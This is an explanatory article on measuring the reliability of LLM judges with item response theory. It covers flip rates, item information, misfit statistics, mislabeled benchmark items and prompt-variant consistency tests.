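Tiwari did compare repeated marks with human ones. The second judge in that study, Qwen2.5-7B, was less consistent than LLaMA-3-8B, with identical marks on 92.3% of answers, but its marks were closer to the human ones. They were off by an average of 18.6 points out of 100, against 27.7 for LLaMA, and their correlation with the human marks was somewhat higher, at 0.340. But two judges are too few to establish a trend, and the answers came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, so they were probably much worse than the answers most teams need to grade. The study also doesn't show how many items were consistently wrong, because the judges gave marks instead of pass/fail verdicts.

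Norman and colleagues don't count stable errors, but their figures are enough for a rough estimate. They report how often each judge's verdict matched the label on JudgeBench, and how often its individual runs agreed with its own majority verdict. Qwen 3 8B's runs agreed with its majority verdict 98.7% of the time, so at most 1.3% of its verdicts dissented. An item that flipped in five runs must have at least one dissenting verdict, so at most 5 × 1.3%, or 6.5%, of the items can have flipped. Qwen's verdict was wrong on 35.5% of the items. Even if every item that flipped was also wrong, that leaves 29% of the items, about 100 out of 350, on which the judge was wrong in all five runs.

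The same calculation for three newer judges, which had three runs per item, gives mixed results.

| Judge | Wrong verdicts | Items that flipped, at most | Wrong without a flip, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 35.5% | 6.5% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.4% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.3% |

For Qwen 3 8B, at least four in five errors were stable, so a flip queue could have found at most one in five. For GPT-5.4, at least 46% of errors were stable, and at least one in ten of its stable verdicts was wrong. The minimum for the other two judges is close to zero because they made so few errors that the items that flipped could account for nearly all of them. The published averages can't show whether they did, so these judges' errors may still have been stable.

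These minimums are approximate. The error rates and the repeatability figures come from separate runs, and the repeatability tests used both orders of the answers, so the calculation assumes the judges behaved alike in both. Three runs are a weak test of stability. JudgeBench is deliberately hard, so error rates on ordinary work may be much lower. The researchers also turned off or limited the models' reasoning to make the judges comparable. A team that lets GPT-5.4 reason before judging may see fewer errors, but Althoubi's results are a reason to check whether the remaining errors are more stable.

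Researchers have measured the repeatability of current frontier judges fairly well. Most recently, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* used Claude Opus 4.8 as its judge and found that a single verdict matched the majority of eight runs 97.7% of the time. Researchers have also measured accuracy against labels for models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But none of these studies reports how many of a frontier judge's unanimous verdicts were wrong. Zhu's checklist study does have dependable labels, but it covers only Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

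Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict from their study along with its item, run and answer order. Anyone could then find how many stable errors each judge made, without any new judging, by counting the items on which its verdict was always the same and contradicted the label.

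## What does item response theory say about where a test is uninformative?

Test designers learn little about a student's ability from a question that almost every student at that level gets right, and just as little from one that almost all of them get wrong. Item response theory expresses this in a formula with the same symmetry as the flip rate. Test designers can therefore skip both kinds of question, but someone looking for a judge's errors still needs to check them.

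### The judge as a test-taker

A score on an ordinary test depends on which items the test includes. The same people can look mostly weak on one test and mostly strong on another, even if both measure the same ability. In *A Theory of Test Scores*, Lord (1952) looked for a measure of ability that would stay the same when the items changed. He modeled each item separately, with a curve that gives the probability of a correct answer at each level of ability.

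Lord took his curve from the normal distribution. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, used the logistic curve instead, which is easier to work with and differs from Lord's by less than 0.01 once the scales match. In Birnbaum's two-parameter model, a respondent of ability θ gets an item right with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(-a(θ - b))).

A judge can take the place of the student, with the outputs it grades or compares as the items. A verdict is correct when it matches the reference label. P is the chance of a correct verdict, or 1 - p, where p is the chance of a wrong verdict, as before.

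The difficulty b is on the same scale as θ, and P is 0.5 when the two are equal. The discrimination a determines how steeply P rises around that point. With a = 1.5, a judge one unit above the item's difficulty is right 82% of the time, and one a unit below is right 18% of the time. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. If a is zero, every judge has the same chance of being right, so the item doesn't measure ability. The scale has no natural zero, so analysts often set the average ability in the group to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

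A judge's ability in this sense is only its tendency to agree with the answer key. If the key contains errors, a judge that makes the same errors gets credit for them.

To estimate a and b, researchers need answers from many respondents, scored against a key. Birnbaum reports that Lord fitted a logistic model to 3,000 examinees and 90 items. Studies of language models usually have few respondents and many items. In *Lost in Benchmarks*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a four-parameter logistic model to 12 language models' answers to 41,871 benchmark questions. Each question's parameters therefore rest on at most 12 right-or-wrong outcomes, which are enough to show broad patterns but too few to reveal much about a single question.

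### Item information

Item information measures how much a response to an item narrows the estimate of ability. Birnbaum's definition compares how fast the expected score rises with ability to how much the score varies by chance. For one item scored 1 or 0, the expected score is P and the variance is P(1-P). The slope of the logistic curve is aP(1-P). Information is the squared slope divided by the variance:

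I = [aP(1-P)]² / [P(1-P)] = a²P(1-P).

An item's information peaks at a²/4 when P is 0.5 and approaches zero as P approaches 0 or 1, where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability of a correct answer. A test's information is the sum of its items' information, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of that sum (Partchev, 2004, *A visual guide to item response theory*).

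Suppose a judge has θ = 1 and grades three items, all with a = 1.5.

| Difficulty b | P | Information | Flip rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0.989 | 0.024 | 0.022 | Nearly always right |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.5 | Right half the time |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.022 | Nearly always wrong |

The middle item gives about 23 times as much information as either of the others. To get a standard error of 0.3, a tester would need 20 items like the middle one, but 455 like the first or the last.

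A single wrong verdict on the hardest item hardly helps to tell judges of different ability apart, because a judge at θ = 0 would be right 0.2% of the time and a judge at θ = 2 only 4.7% of the time. A verdict with low information is one that was easy to predict from the judge's ability, and it can still be wrong.

Information is also an average over possible outcomes. If the judge got the easy item wrong, that would be strong evidence of a lower ability, but at θ = 1 it happens only about once in 91 runs. On the hard item, the rare and revealing event is a right verdict. (Misfit statistics look for surprises of this kind.)

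Language model benchmarks contain many uninformative questions. In Zhou and colleagues' results, question difficulty rarely exceeds 1.0, while the best models have abilities well above 3.0. Those models are now old, so the gap has probably grown. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, a benchmark can have high reliability overall and still be unreliable for the strongest models, because it provides almost no information about them when every item is easy for them.

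Questions can also be uninformative because they are too hard. *From people to machines*, a post by ramorel, describes a small pilot on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and BBQ, a test of social bias. Nearly half the questions gave no information about frontier models, because every model got them right or every model got them wrong. The post calls such questions wasted tokens, which is fair if the aim is to rank models. But when every model gets a question wrong, either the models share an error or the answer key is mistaken, and both are worth finding.

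### What a flip queue selects

If P is the chance that the judge is right on a repeat, the flip rate is 2P(1-P), and so

I = (a²/2) × flip rate.

Among items with equal discrimination, the ones that flip most are the most informative. This follows from the two formulas, although Lord and Birnbaum were not writing about flips.

A computerized adaptive test selects items in much the same way. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the respondent's ability and chooses the next item. The most common rule, according to *Item Selection Rules in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Barrada, Olea and colleagues), is to pick the item with the most information at the current estimate. A strong student soon gets hard questions and a weak student easy ones, so the test can be shorter. A flip queue picks similar items without a fitted model.

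Flip rate matches information less exactly when discrimination varies between items. An item with a = 0.5 and P = 0.5 has a flip rate of 50% but information of only 0.06, while an item with a = 1.5 and P = 0.9 has a flip rate of only 18% but information of 0.20. Discrimination varies on real tests. In five multiple-choice tests taken by 3,805 people, Birnbaum found that the correlation between an item and the total score ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67, even without the 5% of items that discriminated most and the 5% that discriminated least.

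A badly worded criterion could make every judge flip, regardless of ability. An adaptive test would avoid such an item, but a flip queue would include it.

More importantly, the two methods have different purposes. An adaptive test leaves out the item at b = 4 because its designers already know the item's difficulty and can predict that a respondent at θ = 1 will fail it. That prediction is good enough for estimating ability. But a reviewer wants to correct the verdict, so the failure matters even though it was predictable.

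A team that has only repeated judgments can't tell whether a stable item has a difficulty b of -2 or 4. To estimate b, it would have to score many judges against the item's reference label, and with that label it would already know whether the verdict was wrong.

One way around this is to predict difficulty from an item's text. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, do this for the written criteria a judge uses to grade answers during language model training. The respondent in their model is the answer, not the judge. θ is the answer's quality, and each criterion is an item the answer passes or fails. After each verdict, the method updates its estimate of quality and chooses the most informative criterion to check next.

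When the judge checked only half the criteria, models trained with this method scored within 0.1 points of models trained with a standard method in which it checked them all. The predictions of difficulty were only moderately good, and their rank correlations with measured difficulty ranged from 0.38 to 0.48.

However, that measured difficulty comes from the judge's own verdicts. If the judge wrongly passes almost every answer on some criterion, the criterion looks easy, with P near 1 and little information, and the method will tend to skip it. Skipping it does little harm when the aim is to rank answers, since a verdict that is always "pass" doesn't distinguish between them. But it also makes people less likely to notice the judge's error.

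### Two readings of P

The link between flips and information depends on what P means. Suppose 70% of students of a given ability answer a question correctly. That could mean that each of them has a 70% chance of getting it right on any attempt, or that 70% of them know the answer and would always get it right, while the other 30% never would.

The statistician Paul Holland distinguished these two readings in 1990, and *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) explains them in detail. In the "stochastic subject" reading, P describes chance within one respondent. In the other, P is a proportion among respondents of equal ability, and the randomness comes only from which respondent we draw.

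A judge flips on an item only if its own answer varies by chance between runs. If half the judges at θ = 1 always got the earlier item at b = 1 right and the other half always got it wrong, P would still be 0.5 and the information would still be 0.56, because the share of judges that get the item right would still rise with ability. An adaptive test would choose this item first, but it would not appear in any judge's flip queue because no judge would ever flip on it.

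The founders of the theory described P in different ways. Rasch, who published a version of the model with equal discrimination in 1960, discusses the same person's chance of a correct answer in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*. Lord also writes of the probability that an examinee will answer correctly, but to estimate the curve he suggests grouping examinees by total score and recording the percentage of each group that got the item right. Each examinee answers once, so this measures a proportion among people. Birnbaum defines P for a randomly selected examinee of a given ability and leaves room for both readings. In their 2021 review, *Item Response Theory*, Chen, Li and colleagues describe the sampling view, which treats P as a proportion among people, as probably the more widely accepted one.

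The two readings give the same P if everyone at a given ability has the same chance on the item. Borsboom and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't follow from the rest of the model. Nobody can test it properly on people, because they remember the question and would need what Borsboom and colleagues call "intermediate brainwashing" between attempts. But a language model carries no memory from one run to the next unless someone gives it a record of earlier runs. With caching off, a team can therefore run this test on LLM judges by giving them the same item repeatedly.

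*Application*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, already uses P to describe chance variation within one respondent. It considers attackers who send a model the same harmful prompt many times, and equates the chance of success on each attempt with the response probability in item response theory. The chapter doesn't apply this to flips in a judge's verdicts. The extension is reasonable because a verdict can also change between runs, but whether real judges behave this way needs to be tested with data.

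The data so far suggest a mixture, since Yagubyan's judges split almost evenly on some questions and never flipped on others. Stanford AIMS Lab also notes that most models answer two-outcome items almost deterministically. A judge therefore seems to have a fixed response on many items, and if two equally able judges disagree on such an item, random variation in each judge's answers can't explain the disagreement.

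The textbook has a term for fixed responses like these. It adds a quantity γ to the simplest model, in which a = 1, so that the log-odds of a correct response, ln(P/(1-P)), are

θ - b + γ.

γ is specific to one respondent and one item. It is positive if, for example, a model has memorized the answer to a particular question. It can also be negative, for instance if a judge has a blind spot. Suppose a judge's ability equals an item's difficulty, so that the usual model gives P = 0.5. If γ is -4.5, P is 0.011, and the judge is consistently wrong on an item that is not especially hard for judges like it. This matches the case of an error that is peculiar to one judge, whereas a high b matches an error that most judges share.

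Analysts can't separate γ from chance when each judge is run only once on each item, but they can with repeated runs. A simple check would be to find items that about half of a group of similar judges get right, and then see whether each judge's verdict changes between runs or stays the same. The verdicts that Norman and colleagues plan to release would suit this check well.

### Why ten repeats are not ten items

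Adding up information across items relies on an assumption called local independence, which means that once we know a respondent's ability, the answer to one item doesn't help us predict the answer to another. Across a class of students, answers to different items will be correlated because strong students get more items right, but among students of the same ability the correlation should disappear. The probability of a set of answers at a given ability is then the product of the probabilities of the individual answers.

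Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, point out that this is a strong condition. It can fail if people learn during a long test, or if some items require special knowledge that θ doesn't capture. A judge that starts afresh on every run can't learn from earlier items, but it can have something like special knowledge, or a particular gap. A judge that passes one unjustified refusal because it sounds careful may well pass others for the same reason. These errors therefore occur together, even among judges with the same θ.

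Repeats of one item are an extreme case. If the two-parameter model held exactly for each judge, with a and b known, ten repeats would be as informative as ten new items with the same parameters. But all ten share the same γ, so more repeats improve the estimate of θ - b + γ without separating the judge's general ability (θ) from its peculiarity on this item (γ).

The error can be large. Suppose a = 1, P = 0.5 and γ has a standard deviation of 1 across items. If we count each repeat as adding information of 0.25, we get a standard error of 0.06 after a thousand repeats. But even if we knew θ - b + γ exactly, γ would leave θ uncertain by a standard deviation of 1. New items have different values of γ, which tend to cancel out. If Zhu's judge repeated its mistake about the expansion valve ten times, we would still have learned about only one mistake.

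The same problem affects error rates. If someone labeled all 1,000 items in the running example and treated the 10,000 verdicts as independent, they would put the standard error of the judge's error rate at about 0.25 percentage points. The true standard error is close to 0.8 points, about what one run per item would give, because the verdict never changed on most items.

### How test designers guard against choosing by information alone

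Selecting only the most informative items can also cause problems in ordinary testing. A mathematics test might fill up with algebra because the algebra items discriminate best. Designers prevent this with rules about content. *Effects of Item Bank Design and Item Selection on Content Balance* (2015) describes the rules for Smarter Balanced, an adaptive test for American schools. The test has content specifications written to cover the full range of the school standards, and a blueprint that sets out what it must contain.

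Stanford AIMS Lab recommends similar rules for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Its proposed specification sets a minimum number of items for each category of attack. A team could likewise require its review list to include some items from every type of task. But if it filled each quota with the items that flipped most, it would still miss the consistently wrong ones, so some of the chosen items need to be stable.

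Another problem is that information depends on θ, which the tester doesn't yet know. Suppose a judge's ability is 1 but the early estimate is 3. An item with b = 3 and a = 1.5 appears to have information of 0.56, but at the judge's actual ability it has only 0.10. Barrada, Olea and colleagues list several rules that use a range of abilities instead of a single estimate, and some of these have proved more precise early in a test.

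Designers also limit how often they use the best items, since examinees may share questions that come up too often. Barrada, Mazuela and Olea, in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, discuss a method that spreads use more evenly over the item bank by starting with the least discriminating items and saving the more discriminating ones for later. Other designs choose items partly at random, giving informative items a higher chance. *Effects of Practical Constraints on Item Selection Rules at the Early Stages of Computerized Adaptive Testing* compares three information-based rules with completely random selection, with and without constraints on content and exposure.

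Leaked questions aren't a concern in a review queue, but random selection is still useful there because it gives some respondents items that are uninformative for them according to the model. Their answers show whether the model's predictions hold for those items. A test that always followed the information formula would provide little evidence about items far from the respondent's estimated ability, including a consistently wrong item with a high b.

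Designers can't choose a new item by its information until they know its parameters. Partchev describes a calibration study, in which enough people answer the items before the real test begins. Many testing programs also place a few unscored trial items in a live test. Designers can assign these without regard to information, which lets them collect answers from people who find the items much too easy or much too hard. An audit sample does the same for a judge by sending items to reviewers whether or not the verdict flipped. Auditing takes more work per item, because a trial item usually comes with its answer, while a reviewer has to work out the right verdict on an audited item.

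## Can misfit point to the wrong items?

A team with an answer key and verdicts from many judges can list every verdict that contradicts a label, but the list doesn't show why they disagree. Some of the items are hard, some are of a kind that one judge tends to get wrong, and some have the wrong label. A response misfits when it is very unlikely under the fitted model, and finding these responses helps to tell the three cases apart.

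### Measuring surprise

The standardized residual measures how surprising a single verdict is. Score the verdict X as 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and let P be the model's probability of a match. The residual is the difference between the two, divided by the standard deviation of X:

z = (X - P) / √(P(1 - P)).

Take the earlier example of a judge at θ = 1 and three items with a = 1.5.

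| Difficulty b | P | Residual if wrong | Residual if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0.989 | -9.5 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.5 | -1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.011 | -0.11 | 9.5 |

Missing the easiest item gives a residual of about -9.5. Such a miss happens in about one in 91 runs, far more often than a value of -9.5 would occur in a normal distribution, because X has only two possible values. Missing the hardest item is just as wrong, but it gives a residual of only -0.11 because a miss is expected there. Residuals can therefore draw attention to an error that is peculiar to one judge, but not to an error that is expected from the judge's ability.

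Repeats help here. A single miss on the easy item might be chance, but ten misses in a row would be almost impossible if P really were 0.989. A judge that misses the item every time must have a large negative γ, the judge's peculiarity on that item.

Outfit is the average of the squared residuals, either over one judge's items or over one item's judges. *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics* (Linacre and Wright, 1994) gives its expected value as 1. If a judge grades 100 items, one miss on the easy item above adds 0.9 to its outfit. A related statistic, infit, weights each squared residual by P(1-P), the item information in the simplest model. Linacre and Wright describe a test-taker who misses the easiest of 16 items, gets the next eight right and misses the remaining seven. The outfit is 3.8, but the infit is 1.0 because the weighting almost cancels out the miss on the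 easiest item. Infit therefore gives little weight to the same kind of item that a flip queue leaves out.

Linacre (2002), in *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*, treats mean-square values between 0.5 and 1.5 as good for measurement and warns that a value above 2.0 may come from only one or two observations. Someone looking for errors would want to read those observations.

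The person-fit index l_z summarizes how plausible a judge's whole record is. It starts from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all of the judge's results:

l = Σ [X ln P + (1 - X) ln(1 - P)].

The statistic l_z is l minus its expected value, divided by its standard deviation. A large negative l_z means the record is much less likely than a typical record for a judge of that ability. Missing the easy item in the table puts l about 4.5 below its expected value, while missing the hard one puts it 0.05 above.

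Analysts have often compared l_z with a standard normal distribution, but then the test flags misfit too rarely. Sinharay (2026) explains in *Simplicity Above Elegance* that l_z varies less than that distribution when the ability in the formula is an estimate. The estimate comes from the same responses, so it adapts to some of the misfit. Sinharay derives a simpler form of an existing correction, which gives an index called l_z*.

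A low l_z identifies a judge whose scores fit the model poorly, and sorting that judge's residuals identifies the items with the largest ones. Neither step shows the cause of the misfit. *Rating the Raters*, a 2026 paper on applying item response models to language models, says that poor fit should be read as information about the items, the raters or the thing being measured.

### When stronger judges do worse

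Residuals from many judges on the same item can show a pattern that is not visible in any one judge's record. If the label is wrong, a judge that gets the item right disagrees with the label. Stronger judges get items right more often, so the share of judges that match the label falls as ability rises.

In the two-parameter model, this pattern produces a negative discrimination. With a = -1.5 and b = 0, a judge at θ = -1 matches the label 82% of the time and a judge at θ = 1 matches it 18% of the time. *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) allowed negative values for this reason when fitting models to the results of 161 question-answering systems. The question with the most negative value was why demand for rentals had decreased, and the answer in the key was that demand for higher quality housing had increased.

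Two further parameters describe what happens at the ends of the curve:

P = c + (d - c) / (1 + exp(-a(θ - b))).

The lower asymptote c is the chance that a very weak judge matches the label. With two answers to choose from, guessing gives a c of about 0.5. The upper asymptote d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong judge matches the label. The three-parameter model adds only c and fixes d at 1, while the four-parameter model estimates both. The four-parameter model was originally meant to allow for careless slips by able people, which lower d slightly. A very low d means that even the strongest judges keep contradicting the label, perhaps because the label is wrong, the item has no single best answer, or the item is too hard for every judge in the group.

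### A test for wrong labels

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the upper asymptote to search for wrong reference labels rather than wrong judges, although most of their data came from judging. They gave 20,986 items to 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. Four of the seven benchmarks, including JudgeBench, ask which answer to a prompt is best, and the other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. Six of the models were reward models, which score answers and are often used to train other models.

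Fitting about 80,000 parameters at once could make the fitting routine converge on a poor solution, so Land and Bikel worked in two stages. They first estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items on which success broadly followed the models' accuracy on related items. In this stage they fixed d at 1 and c at the chance level. They then held the abilities constant and fitted 19,164 items one at a time, including those left out of the first stage.

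The estimated d ranked suspicious items poorly. It was practically 1 for 12,357 items and practically 0 for 151, so it barely distinguished the items within each group. Some estimates were also misleading. For example, one mislabeled item got d = 0.73, although a curve that fell to zero fitted its responses better.

The solution was to fit each item twice more, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0. The curve with d = 1 rises toward certain agreement with the label as ability increases. The curve with d = 0 starts at c and falls toward certain disagreement. The score for item i is

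Δℓ_i = ℓ_i(d = 0) - ℓ_i(d = 1),

where ℓ_i is the average log-likelihood per model. A positive score means that the falling curve explains the responses better. Even a score of 0.1 is substantial. Over 114 models, it means that the falling curve makes the observed responses about 90,000 times as likely as the rising curve does. That ratio overstates the evidence, though, because related models tend to make the same mistakes.

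To check the ranking, GPT-5.4 read strong models' arguments for and against each label and classed the label as correct, wrong or subjective. It classed 95.0% of the 200 highest-scoring items as mislabeled. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models contradict the label, reached 91.5%, or seven fewer items. Counting contradictions from all the models reached only 73.5%, so it matters a great deal which models disagree with the label.

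These percentages leave out the subjective items, which a reviewer working down the list would still encounter. GPT-5.4 classed 81% of the 874 items with a positive score as mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the other items.

The more elaborate method also needs many models. With a panel of 15, it was correct on 85.2% of its top 100 items, compared with 84.7% for the simple count. With seven, it was correct on 71%, compared with 75% for the count. A team with a dozen judges would probably lose little by simply checking the items where its best judges disagree with the answer key.

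Land and Bikel call GPT-5.4's classifications weak labels. GPT-5.4 is a strong model, so if strong models share an error, it may well make the same error and reject a correct label. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out errors it shares with the other models. Human review provides some independent support. Land and Bikel read every item with a score above 0.05, except those in the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many real failures but sometimes endorsed a label on an item they considered subjective.

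Many of the errors came from mechanical rules for building items. RM-Bench tests whether judges prefer style to substance by pairing a short correct answer with a longer, flawed one. Some of the short answers are too short to be useful. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, and the answer labeled as better only restates the task in one sentence and contains no code.

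Other errors passed from one benchmark to the next. In one calculus problem, the task is to find how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path, and the right answer is 209.1 meters. When the problem became a multiple-choice question in another benchmark, the answer key changed to 198.7 meters. JudgeBench inherited that key, and its judges must choose between answers of 198.7 and 202.7 meters. Both are wrong, so even a judge that solves the problem correctly has no correct answer to choose.

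### Is the label wrong, or the judge?

The same table of responses can often show whether a judge or a label is wrong. The percentages below are hypothetical shares of judges that agree with the label on an item with two possible verdicts.

| Weakest judges | Middle judges | Strongest judges | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | All but one | The one strong judge made an error of its own |
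| 50% | 55% | 85% | The item is hard and the label is correct |
| 50% | 30% | 5% | The label is wrong, or the strongest judges share an error |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | The label is wrong, or all the judges share an error |

In the top row, the judge's residual is large because similar judges get the item right. In the second row, weaker judges often make errors, but these are not surprising. We can't resolve the last two rows from the responses alone.

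Land and Bikel treated all the labels in GPQA Diamond as correct, because experts wrote the questions and people without specialist knowledge can't reliably check the answers. Even so, six of the 165 questions had positive scores. On these, weaker models seemed to answer almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same plausible option. If the experts are right, the strong models share an error. But Ding found questions in the same benchmark that looked ambiguous or mislabeled, so some of the six labels may be wrong, and only someone who works out the answers can tell.

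Wrong labels can make judges look worse than they are. Of the 241 JudgeBench items that Land and Bikel fitted, 21 (about 9%) had positive scores. In Norman and colleagues' tests on that benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each contradicted fewer than 5% of the labels, so bad labels could account for many of their apparent errors. Bad labels can't account for most of Qwen 3 8B's apparent errors, because it contradicted more than a third of the labels.

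Agreement with the key can also be suspicious. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model with a high score on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, agreed with 78% of the labels on preference items that the method had flagged as wrong, while other reward models agreed with 38%. A leaderboard counts each of these agreements as correct. The model may have seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which, and they note that a model might match a benchmark's labeling patterns for other reasons.

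The method depends on most of the labels being right. If the key were wrong in the same way on most items, the method would flag the correct labels, because θ measures agreement with the key.

### Items on which every model agrees

Before fitting, Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items (8% of the total) because every generative model (all but the six reward models) gave the same answer. These items don't show how success changes with ability, so the curves can't be compared. But any items on which every judge makes the same error would be among those dropped.

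Every generative model contradicted the label on 27 of these items. Land and Bikel examined all 27 by hand and judged 22 to be mislabeled and five subjective. They did not conclude for any item that the label was right and all the models were wrong. Four of the mislabeled items were versions of one problem, which asks for the value of a continued fraction. The supposedly correct answer to each version miscopies the fraction in its first line.

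This result is some evidence that when every judge contradicts the label, the label is usually wrong. It doesn't show that shared errors are rare, because the panel included very weak models. On a hard item, some weak models will match the label by luck, so the panel won't be unanimous. The items that every judge gets "wrong" therefore tend to be ones where the label is obviously wrong, such as a recipe request where the answer labeled better is a one-sentence summary. A panel of only strong judges would be unanimous on more items, and more of those might be shared errors.

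The other 1,658 items got less attention because every generative model matched the label. Most of these labels are probably right, and many of the items are clear safety cases. But an item with a wrong label also looks perfect if every model makes the same mistake. This could easily happen when the labels come from language models. In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, for example, two LLM judges labeled the answers, and the benchmark kept only the cases where they agreed. Any error the two judges shared went into the answer key, and other judges that make the same error will match it.

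### Questions that break the pattern

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for flawed questions with simpler statistics. Their starting point is that most benchmarks report a model's average score. If that score captures everything the answers reveal about ability, then the Rasch model must hold, in which all items have the same discrimination. The chance of a right answer then rises with ability on every question, so models that do well on one question should tend to do well on any other. A question that breaks this pattern deserves a second look. The researchers measured it in three ways:

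- The tetrachoric correlation treats each right or wrong result as a continuous score cut off at a threshold, and estimates how the underlying scores for two questions are correlated. The researchers averaged it over all the other questions.
- The item scalability coefficient compares a question's total covariance with the other questions to the amount that chance would produce.
- The item-total correlation relates success on the question to the model's total score.

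None of the three statistics should be negative if the assumptions hold. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. All three statistics found them faster than a method based on how much the models' answers varied. The three flagged partly different questions, and none found all 88.

For a wider test, the researchers took results for nine benchmarks from HELM, a public leaderboard, covering 40 to 91 models each. They used the tetrachoric correlation to choose 50 questions per benchmark for review, mostly by specialists such as doctors and a native Thai speaker. On the benchmark with the highest rate of confirmed flaws, the reviewers found them in 84% of the 50 questions.

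One flawed question, from a safety benchmark, used Australian slang to ask for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better because they avoided the harmful stereotype. Correcting flawed questions can change model rankings. According to Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before an earlier revision of the benchmark and second from the top afterward.

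The flaws included ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, and errors by the automatic grader. On one GSM8K problem, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". It would have rejected "$7.00" on every repeat, yet the researchers found this consistent error in a table of the grader's own verdicts. When they checked the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 had a flaw, and 93% of those flaws were grading errors.

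A team could try the same approach on an LLM judge by having it grade many systems' answers to the same questions, then looking for questions that the generally better systems fail. This is an inference from the study, because the grader in this example followed a simple rule. The method also needs the judge to be right often enough for the total scores to rank the systems sensibly. It can't detect every stable error. If the judge passes every answer to a question, good or bad, the results don't vary and there is no correlation to calculate.

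A sound question can also show a negative correlation if the benchmark measures several skills and the question depends on one that otherwise strong models lack. Truong and colleagues found that precision improved with the number and variety of models. They recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, which is more than most teams use to check a judge.

### Residuals without an answer key

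Researchers can also calculate residuals from the judges' marks alone. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, did this for 17 small open-weight judges that marked 1,600 news summaries from SummEval on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Their model predicts each mark from the summary's quality, the judge's severity and how hard it is to get high marks on that criterion. For each combination of summary and criterion, they averaged the size of the residuals across the judges, and did the same for eight human raters.

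The cases with large residuals were mostly different for people and for LLM judges, with a correlation of only 0.145, so the cases that people find difficult are a poor predictor of which cases are difficult for these judges. The two groups agreed more on which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.372. Between the larger judges and the three expert raters, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.688, but the one for residuals was still just 0.092. The biggest difference was on consistency, which requires checking the summary against the article. The judges had large residuals on 74.7% of the consistency cases, compared with 50.8% for the human raters.

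However, these residuals measure how far a mark is from what the model predicts using the judges' own marks, not how far it is from the correct mark. If every judge overrates a summary on all four criteria, the model estimates the summary's quality as high, and the residuals stay small.

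## Can a judge be certified without an answer key?

A team with one judge and no reference labels can still check whether the judge's marks stay consistent when the prompt changes slightly. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, build a two-phase test on this idea. Phase 1 needs no human marks, and Phase 2, meant only for judges that pass Phase 1, compares the judge with people. Both phases can reject a bad judge, but a judge that is consistently wrong can pass either one.

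### Prompt variants as test questions

So far the judge has been the test-taker. Choi and colleagues instead treat the item being judged, such as a summary, as the test-taker. The test questions are four versions of the judge's prompt: the original, one with typos in a few prominent words, one with extra line breaks, and one with five verbs or adjectives replaced by synonyms.

The judges give marks on a scale, so the researchers use the graded response model, which extends the two-parameter model to ordered marks. The probability that item j gets a mark of at least k under prompt variant p is

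P(Y_pj ≥ k) = 1/(1 + exp(-α_p(θ_j - β_pk))).

Here θ_j is the item's quality, α_p determines how strongly marks depend on quality under that variant, and β_pk is the quality at which an item has a 50% chance of getting k or higher. Suppose α is 2 and the thresholds for marks of 4 and 5 are 0.5 and 1.5. An item with θ = 1 then has a 73% chance of getting at least 4 and a 27% chance of getting 5, so it gets exactly 4 about 46% of the time. A yes/no criterion has only one threshold, so the formula reduces to the two-parameter model.

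Each variant has its own α and β, but all four share the same θ for each item. If a typo makes the judge stricter, the thresholds can rise without changing the items' estimated quality.

Choi and colleagues describe θ as an intrinsic property of the item. But they estimate it from one judge's marks, so in practice it measures how highly that judge rates the item.

### Phase 1: is the judge steady?

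Phase 1 has two measures. For prompt consistency, the researchers group the items by the mark they received under one variant, calculate the variance of θ within each group, and average these variances. They repeat this for each variant, which gives four averages. The measure is

C_V = σ_V / μ_V,

where σ_V is the standard deviation of the four averages and μ_V is their mean. A judge passes if C_V is at most 0.10.

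The other measure is marginal reliability,

ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + E[σ²]),

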